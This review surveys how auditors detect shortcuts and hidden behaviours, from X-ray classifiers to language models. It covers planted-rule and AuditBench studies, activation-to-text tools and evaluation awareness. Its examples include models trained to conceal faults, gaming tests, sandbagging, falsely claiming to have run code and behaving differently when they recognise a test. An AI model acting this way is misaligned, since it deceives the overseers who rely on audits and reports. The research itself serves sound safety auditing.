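Researchers disagree about whether medical models must be explainable before doctors use them. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to provide useful explanations of decisions about individual patients, and that safety should rest on thorough validation instead. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) also warns against requiring explanations that a separate method produces afterwards. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still describes such explanations as unstable and often unfaithful to how the model works. The experiments with planted cues in X-rays support these criticisms, since heatmaps highlighted a hospital tag even for models that ignored it.

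External validation can miss a shortcut because the external data may carry the same cue. DeGrave and colleagues had raised this problem a year earlier. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If COVID-19 patients differ from other patients in these respects at both the familiar hospital and the new one, a shortcut will work at both. Even the AUC of 0.70 in Spain may therefore overstate how well the networks recognised the disease.

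Zech and colleagues describe a fault that testing at more hospitals might never reveal. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. A model that relies on the tube could do well wherever doctors use this treatment, but it would miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, those who have not yet received a tube.

This is a good argument against relying on external accuracy alone, but it does not show that explanations are necessary. A tester who thinks of the tube can collect X-rays of untreated patients, and matching can remove correlations with anything the hospital has recorded.

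DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their results support a weaker claim, because data from another hospital revealed the problem first and the heatmaps needed confirmation from edited images. Their proposal is compatible with much of what Ghassemi and colleagues argue, because a heatmap that is too unreliable to guide a doctor's decision about one patient can still give an auditor, who has time to check it, a cue worth testing.

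## Hidden decision rules in language models

An X-ray classifier gives only a diagnosis, but a language model can also explain its answer. The explanation may be accurate, or it may omit what changed the answer, as it did for the loan decisions that depended on religion. If it is accurate, a developer can learn the cue by asking the model, and an internal method that finds the same cue adds nothing. A fair comparison therefore has to measure what an internal method finds beyond what the model's own explanations would have revealed.

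### Planted rules with true and false explanations

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled both the rule a model follows and the explanation it gives. They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to make a yes-or-no decision from ten named fields. In one scenario, the fields describe a car and the model decides whether to buy it. In another, they describe a request and the model decides whether to break a safety policy.

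Each model learned its own decision tree, a series of questions such as whether the level of oversight is low and whether the estimated risk is above 70. Each tree used one to four of the fields, and the others had no effect on its answer. The researchers kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of new inputs, so they knew which fields each one relied on.

A third of the models also learned to state the true rule as their reason. Another third learned to state a false rule that used none of the fields in the true rule, and the rest had no training in giving reasons. To get a reason, the researchers started the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue.

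The auditor was a fixed pair of larger language models. GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the audited model's answers and, in some cases, either that model's stated reasons or the output of one internal tool. It wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 used this rule to predict the audited model's answers to 90 other inputs.

### A limit on what internal access can add

Let *Y* be the model's answer to a new input *X*, *D* the ten examples, *V* the model's stated reason and *W* the output of an internal tool. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses the listed evidence. Zhong and colleagues prove that:

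0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *I* is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the other evidence. The unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip contains about 0.69 nats.

Suppose the evidence without the tool gives a probability *p* that the answer is "yes", and the tool changes this to *q*. The best guess is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*) before and max(*q*, 1 − *q*) after, so the chance of being right can't rise by more than |*q* − *p*|. Pinsker's inequality limits |*q* − *p*| to the square root of half the information gained. Averaging over all cases gives the bound.

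If a tool removes 0.02 nats of uncertainty, for example, accuracy can rise by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. If the model's stated reason already gives the whole rule, no uncertainty remains, so an interpretability tool can't add anything.

The bound is consistent with internals being informative, since a good enough tool could remove all the remaining uncertainty. Once a tool provides 0.5 nats, the limit is 50 points, the most any tool could add to guessing. The bound also compares perfect predictors, but a real auditor may benefit from a tool that adds no information and only presents existing information in a more usable form.

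### What the tools added

The table shows the auditor's average accuracy. RelP is a gradient method that uses rules from LRP. The logit lens converts a model's intermediate activations into words as if they were its final activations. Circuit tracing uses transcoders to follow how internal features affect each other.

| Evidence besides the ten examples | No trained reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
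|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

When the model's stated reasons were true, asking the model for its reasons did at least as well as any internal method. When the reasons were missing or false, the gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points. Autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens never improved on the examples alone by more than half a point.

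The gradient methods may have an advantage partly because the auditor reasons poorly from examples. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that knew the rule was a decision tree and chose each answer by majority vote among many trees that fit the ten examples. With no internal access, it scored 78.5% on the models with false reasons, almost the same as RelP.

Gradients were much better at showing which fields mattered. The researchers used F1 to score the fields the auditor named. F1 is high only if the auditor names most of the right fields and few wrong ones. For models without trained reasons, RelP raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. Accuracy rose less because predicting answers also requires the exact thresholds, and a four-field tree has 15 decision points. Someone looking for a spurious feature mainly needs to know which feature the model uses, so F1 is more relevant here than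 accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. In the car scenario, they tested how well three facts explained the score a tool gave to a field: which field it was, what value it had, and whether it was part of the rule. Being part of the rule explained a further 56% of the variation in RelP's scores after the other two facts, but only 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, which explained 47% of their variation. The tool could show that the model represented the car's colour, for instance, but not whether the answer depended on it.

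In another experiment, an AI coding agent made 78 attempts over about 25 hours to improve the auditor. The agent gained one or two points over RelP but found no new kind of useful signal.

These results are bad for autoencoders and circuit tracing, because a small model with clearly labelled fields should be an easy case. But the experiment doesn't compare internal methods with targeted tests. The auditor could not choose inputs, so it could not change one field at a time and see whether the answer changed. With ten labelled fields, this test would probably be the most direct way to find the rule.

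### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Pando limited the auditor's search to rules about ten fields. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a more open search in *AuditBench*, in which the auditor had to discover what was wrong with a model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety.

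Hidden behaviours include more than reliance on spurious features. A model that flatters everyone has a fault, but no particular cue in the input triggers it. Other hidden behaviours do depend on an improper cue. For example, one model gives researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback but treats other users normally, so the user's employer affects its feedback much as a hospital tag affects a diagnosis. Because AuditBench includes both kinds of behaviour, its success rates don't estimate how often auditors find shortcuts. Its evidence about how auditors use their tools is more relevant to finding shortcuts, because in both cases the auditor starts without knowing what to look for.

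The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. All of the models then learned not to admit to it, unlike a model with an ordinary shortcut. Some learned this by imitating evasive replies, while others had a stronger form of training, called KTO, that also penalised confessions.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It investigated each model, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour. With plain chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

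Three black-box tools changed how it could question the model. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, it continues a piece of text outside the chat format. On their own, these tools made almost no difference. They worked much better with scaffolding, in which another language model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor and collected the results:

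| Tool added to plain chat | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% | — |
| Prefilling | — | 51.6% |
| User sampling | — | 53.2% |
| Text completion | — | 58.0% |

The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering, which changes a model's activations to alter its replies. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tools' effect depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model. The average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions, but hardly changed for models that learned from conversations. After KTO, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

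The success of the best black-box tool also depended on how the model was trained. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on models with the milder document training. On models trained with conversations and KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The 58.0% average therefore depends on the mix of models in the benchmark, and nobody knows which of them most resembles a model whose fault arose by accident.

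### Evidence that the auditor fails to use

Several tools produced good evidence that did not help the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the auditor didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without scaffolding, the auditor never tried it.

A tool can also lead an auditor away from a better approach. When researchers gave the auditor transcripts from Petri, a program that automatically tests models in many conversations, its success rate fell to 30.9%, partly because it pursued themes from the transcripts instead of questioning the model itself. The rate was even lower, at 22.3%, when the tool steered the model towards honesty, because steered models often reported faults they did not have.

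In other cases, the auditor looked at the right evidence but drew no useful conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. An autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check whether the model wrote code to fit the tests.

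Autoencoders helped with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. For one version, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 with autoencoders, after features about regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, but two scaffolded black-box tools succeeded in 15. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Scaffolded user sampling exposed the cue because the model wrote user messages in which the user said they worked at Anthropic.

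The gap is similar to the one with heatmaps, which look unremarkable to people even though a trained detector could use them to tell faulty networks from sound ones. A tool's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help an audit. The gap may shrink with better auditors, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is weak by the standards of late 2026.

### An audit by human teams

Access to a model's internals appeared more useful in a contest between human teams. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that score its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim.

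Sheshadri and colleagues describe a contest in which three of four teams found a model's hidden decision rule. Those three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This suggests that access to weights and data matters, but four teams are too few to be sure. Because the successful teams had both, the contest can't show how much each contributed. In a later contest, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

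### Hints that a model does not mention

A hint test checks whether a model's stated reasons mention a cue that the tester planted. The tester asks a counterfactual pair of questions, identical except that one includes a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B when the hint is present but its written reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

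Turpin and colleagues used a subtler hint in a 2023 study that Zhong and colleagues cite. They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" too often on new questions and justified those answers with arguments that did not mention the pattern.

This is strong evidence that a developer cannot rely on a model's explanation to reveal its shortcuts, although some explanations may be accurate. A hint test covers only hints that someone has thought of. The automated search in *Biases in the Blind Spot* extends this kind of test to cues that a language model generates.

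Hint tests can also check methods that examine a model's internals, because the tester knows which answers the hint changed. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) use hint tests to check a new kind of tool that translates activations into text.

### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced this tool at Anthropic in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation *R*(*z*). Training reduces the average error:

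Error = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

If the text leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstruction should be less accurate. This formula does not require the text to be readable English, so the researchers first train both parts on ordinary summaries and then penalise the verbalizer for departing too far from that style. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

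One investigation with this tool uncovered a spurious cue in a commercial model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The NLA's texts suggested that the model had treated small details in the prompt as signs that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

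Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an AI agent use the tool to audit Marks, Treutlein and colleagues' model. The agent found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools did, and could succeed without the training data. This result is better than those of white-box tools in AuditBench, although it concerns a single model.

The NLA's texts often contain false details. For example, when a passage mentioned a dynasty, the NLA's text might name a king who did not appear in the passage. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words, because these themes are more likely to be true.

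*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) argues that the problem is more basic than false details. A successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text may still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, "the model relies on the hospital tag" and "the model sees the hospital tag but ignores it" might both lead the reconstructor to much the same activation, though only one would be right about whether the model relies on the tag.

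Several experiments support this criticism:

- *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) finds that the reconstruction test does not penalise false additions. A text can pass even though some of its claims are wrong.
- Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, asked monitors to pick a true account of a conversation from closely matched false ones. Monitors that read NLA texts could identify the right conversation but barely separated the true account from the false ones. A monitor that read the conversation itself almost always could.
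- Bazzani and Mossing found that all their tests improved early in an NLA's training, but that long training could make some auditing results worse. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee better audits.

The criticism is convincing for texts that nobody has checked, but weaker for the discovery about Russian answers, because the text was used only as a lead. NLAs may also recover information that a model's replies conceal. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing verbalizers, without further training, could recover words that models had learned to hide.

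### Training a small part of the model

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test for suspected hidden behaviours that can be used when the trigger is unknown. The researchers train a model on examples of the suspected behaviour but adjust only a small share of the available parameters. They hypothesise that a model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form will learn to show it openly with fewer adjustments.

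The test compares training a fraction *p* of the parameters with training all of them:

Recovered elicitability = (behaviour score after training a fraction *p*) / (behaviour score after training all)

A value near 1 means the limited training was enough. The tester compares it with values for other models or for unrelated behaviours, because some behaviours are easier to learn.

In one experiment, researchers planted five behaviours in language models, including ignoring risks and flaws in the user's reasoning. The models showed these behaviours only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the reply. Using ten black-box attacks, including prefilling, the researchers could not distinguish these models from sound ones. After they trained 5% of the parameters without the trigger, each faulty model showed its behaviour more than its sound counterpart did.

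The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it has not run, but ordinary test prompts did not reveal these false claims. An earlier large search had found prompts that triggered them, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

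The researchers also separated seven AuditBench models from the original model, using examples related but not identical to the hidden behaviours. These were favourable cases, since they chose models that showed their behaviours clearly. They have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

The method could help someone who suspects that a model makes a certain kind of mistake but doesn't know which spurious feature triggers it. For example, a bank might suspect that its model sometimes rejects creditworthy applicants but not know which ones. A positive result would justify searching for the trigger but would not identify it.

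### When a model recognises a test

A language model may behave differently in a behavioural test than in ordinary use, because test prompts often look artificial and the model can use this as a cue. If it does, its behaviour in the test is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that this problem undermines the evidence from evaluations and will become harder to detect as models improve.

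*Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites government tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. By December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The 80% figure measures correct identification and the 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, so comparing them doesn't show the size of the increase. Neither figure measures how often the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

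Counterfactual pairs can miss a language model's reliance on a spurious feature if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. For example, if a tester submits two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion, and the model treats both as part of a fairness test, it might ignore religion in both and still use it for real applicants. A difference between the two answers would still be good evidence of reliance, but finding no difference would be weaker evidence against reliance than it is for an image classifier.

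Internal methods can help by detecting when a model represents a prompt as a possible test. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that simple probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B could separate test prompts from real ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA texts mentioned a test more often for evaluations than for real conversations, and less often when the researchers rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic.

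Šekrst and Geld reply that the activations might represent only that a prompt looks artificial, not a belief that it is a test. The evidence so far fits both explanations. Internal methods also can't recover a shortcut that the model doesn't use during the test, since the relevant activity may not occur. To find such a shortcut, an auditor needs activations from ordinary use.

Methods that examine a model's internals are increasingly needed because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

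In a statement published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms, which has proved difficult, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text has been easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

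## Costs, access and the order of work

The choice of method also depends on the tester's resources and what the developer lets them see. Targeted tests mostly take human time, though language models have greatly reduced the time needed for some of that work. Interpretability methods range from heatmaps that take a fraction of a second to autoencoders that require a sizeable share of the computing power used to train the model.

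### What a targeted test costs

Gardner and colleagues spent one to three minutes editing each example for most of their ten datasets, or about 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 examples. Sentences for the grammar parser took 15 minutes each, or 250 hours per 1,000, and they made only 150. These times are for experts who already knew the dataset.

Automated edits cost far less. A full run of UNMASK on MNLI cost Ravuru and Srivastava $9.54 in language-model fees, of which $7.12 went on writing and checking the edits. The run produced between 27 and 421 usable pairs for each of the ten patterns, at about half a cent per pair, counting a pair once for every pattern it tested. The fees don't include the researchers' time or the cost of checking the edits by hand.

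Li and colleagues put the cost of a ten-round SAIA run on images at about $3, with each round taking 10 to 20 minutes on a single graphics card. Most runs stop after two to four rounds. But each run covers only one object, so running it for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take roughly 330 to 1,330 hours on one card.

Testers also have to query the model, and the number of queries rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. Let *s* be the share of pairs on which the answer changes, and *d* the share that change in one direction minus the share that change in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly:

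Pairs needed ≈ 8*s*/*d*²

If the hospital tag changes 32% of answers, all towards "diseased", then the share of answers that change (*s*) and the net effect (*d*) are both 0.32, and 25 pairs are enough. If 10% of answers change but the net effect is only 3.7 points, the size of the religion effect on loans, the tester needs about 580 pairs, or 1,160 queries.

### How test sets wear out

A tester can run the same pairs on every later model. Ravuru and Srivastava used one set of edits for both BERT and RoBERTa, with three training runs of each. Gardner and colleagues recommend writing edits without looking at a model's answers, so that the set doesn't reflect that model's quirks. They would also like dataset creators to publish such edits with the dataset, because when tests come out years later, researchers have already designed models and drawn conclusions from misleading scores.

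A test set loses value when its items, or others made in the same way, enter the training data, as BERT's perfect score on HANS showed. Ravuru and Srivastava left their edited pairs out of the data they used to correct the classifiers so they could still test on them. Repeated use can also make a test less reliable, even if nobody trains on it. If a developer compares many versions of a model on the same 200 pairs and releases the best, its score will partly reflect luck.

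Rebuilding an overused test set by its original procedure can correct for the reuse, but the new set will contain the same correlations between cues and labels. Gardner and colleagues cite researchers who rebuilt the ImageNet test set this way to see whether years of reuse had inflated scores.

Once every model passes a test, the test no longer helps anyone choose between those models. It is still worth running because a later model may learn the shortcut that the test detects.

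### What it costs to look inside

Gradient heatmaps take little computing. A plain gradient takes one backward pass, which needs about as much computing as a few predictions, and integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 50 passes. Looking at the heatmaps usually takes longer than producing them. At ten seconds each, a person would need nearly three hours to look at 1,000.

Sparse autoencoders can require much more computing power and storage. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a suite of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models. Training them took over 20% of the computing power used for GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, or more than 22 million gigabytes. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the computing power at about 15% of that used to train the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

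Most of this expense comes from covering every layer. One autoencoder with 131,000 features processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight chips. At that speed, training on the full 8 billion activations would take about a day. The activations for one location in the nine-billion-parameter model filled about 100 tebibytes. A team that studies only one layer, or a much smaller model such as an X-ray classifier, would need far less computing time and storage.

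A new model requires new autoencoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the new suite that Google's researchers trained for Gemma 3, which covers five sizes of model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as before. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from the autoencoders for the base versions instead of training from scratch. A developer who only fine-tunes a model may be able to save money in the same way. Google also publishes these autoencoders, so outside researchers can study Gemma without paying for the training.

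People then have to work out what the features mean. The first suite has more than 30 million features, although many probably overlap, and labelling them all at one minute each would take more than 500,000 hours. McDougall and colleagues use a language model instead of human raters to assess how interpretable the features are. An auditor can also label only the features that affect the behaviour in question, as Marks and colleagues did with 67 features.

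For image classifiers, Singla and Feizi had five workers judge each of 1,160 neurons, which took 5,800 judgements and covered 232 classes. Covering all 1,000 classes would have taken 25,000 judgements, which they considered too expensive. Neuhaus and colleagues later covered all 1,000 with one researcher in about 13 hours, so the amount of labour depends heavily on how the labelling task is designed.

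Labels collected for one network can also be used to test others. Singla and Feizi's workers saw only five images per neuron. In a second survey, their labels were 95% accurate when extended to the 65 images that most activated each neuron. The resulting dataset has 52,521 images with core or spurious regions marked, and anyone can use it to test another classifier through its outputs alone.

### Who can see what

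Anyone who can query a model can test it with counterfactual pairs. Gradient methods, neuron analysis and autoencoders require access to the model's weights or activations, which a company may not share with a hospital that buys its classifier.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside auditors need white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access, which includes the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. At the time, publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary models had mainly examined inputs and outputs.

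One argument for white-box access is that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones they choose. A developer who knows the test can also change the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. This is a good reason to distrust a pass on a known test, but a secret test set would prevent that kind of tampering without white-box access.

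Another argument for access to a model's activations is that it can provide stronger evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a language model gives different answers to conservative and liberal users. Black-box tests can only accumulate examples in which the answers do not differ. If no classifier could tell from the activations which kind of user the model was talking to, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. This is right in principle, but a classifier may fail just because it is weak. If it succeeds, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model uses the information.

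Much of the paper's evidence concerns attacks, where gradients help auditors find inputs that make a model fail. The case for white-box access is weaker for spurious features, since white-box tools have had mixed success at finding hidden behaviours. Here the training data may be more useful than the weights. An auditor who has the X-rays can count how often a tag accompanies the disease and look for other differences between the hospitals.

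*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper overstates the case when it describes the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, because a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. But its main position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who accept that queries are useful and argue that they are not enough.

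Developers worry that deeper access could leak their weights or trade secrets, and leaked weights could also help people misuse a model. Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never lets them copy the weights. They could first develop the analyses on a mock model. Designing such an interface is difficult, because some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.
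- Auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
- Contracts and laws could impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

One argument for giving auditors access is that employees may pose a greater risk of leaking know-how than auditors do, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other. This is a fair reply to concerns about trade secrets, but each additional person with access still adds some risk.

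An auditor without access to the weights can also search a similar public model for possible shortcuts, then test for them in the closed model. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models. Shortcuts may also transfer if the two models were trained on similar data.

### From a suspect to a permanent test

The costs suggest an order of work, which the hospital-tag model can illustrate. Take the model that was right on 98% of tagged and 70% of untagged diseased patients, and on 60% of tagged and 96% of untagged healthy ones. On an ordinary test set of 2,000 patients, it makes 92 errors:

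| Patients | Images | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, tagged | 950 | 19 |
| Diseased, untagged | 50 | 15 |
| Healthy, tagged | 50 | 20 |
| Healthy, untagged | 950 | 38 |

The developer doesn't yet know that the tag matters, so they don't have this table. They start by searching for suspect features, beginning with the methods that take the least work. One such method is grouping the errors. Of the 58 healthy patients whom the model wrongly calls diseased, 20 have a tag (34%), compared with 5% of all healthy patients. Someone looking through these images might notice how common the tag is. Grouping errors would not reveal the tag if it always accompanied the disease.

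The developer can make a heatmap for each "diseased" prediction and cluster the heatmaps. One cluster may highlight the corner with the tag. Heatmaps can miss a cue that affects the whole image, such as the scanner's contrast, and can highlight a tag that the model ignores. The developer should therefore also ask radiologists and a language model to suggest possible cues, and check the hospital's records for anything that predicts the diagnosis. Training an autoencoder makes sense only if these methods find too little and the stakes justify the cost. An outsider without access to the weights can still group errors, hide parts of the image and collect suggestions.

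Next, the developer makes counterfactual pairs for each suspected feature. For the tag, the developer takes X-rays of 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients and makes a tagged and an untagged version of each. This would take about 3 to 10 hours at one to three minutes per edit, the pace of Gardner and colleagues' experts, and a script that pastes tags would be faster. The developer also makes a control version with a meaningless mark of the same size. If a feature is too hard to edit, such as the patient's age, the developer can compare patients who match in other respects, but may miss a difference that nobody recorded.

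The developer then runs all three versions, which takes 600 queries. The tag changes at least 32% of the answers. If the control mark changes only 2%, the tag's meaning probably accounts for most of the effect. A small effect from the tag would be harder to interpret, because the model might also recognise the hospital from the scanner's contrast. The developer should therefore also change the suspected features together, although this cannot show how much each one contributes.

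Reliance on a tag is clearly improper, so the developer corrects the model, runs the pairs again and keeps them as a test for every later version. The pairs should stay out of the training data, and some should remain hidden from the people who train the model. If the correction involved training on X-rays with pasted tags, the test should also include tags in other fonts and positions, since the model may have learned to ignore only tags like those it was trained on.

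The permanent test covers only the tag. A retrained model may rely on the scanner's contrast instead, and the test's paired X-rays would not reveal this because both images in a pair have the same contrast. The developer therefore has to repeat the search for possible spurious features with each new version of the model.
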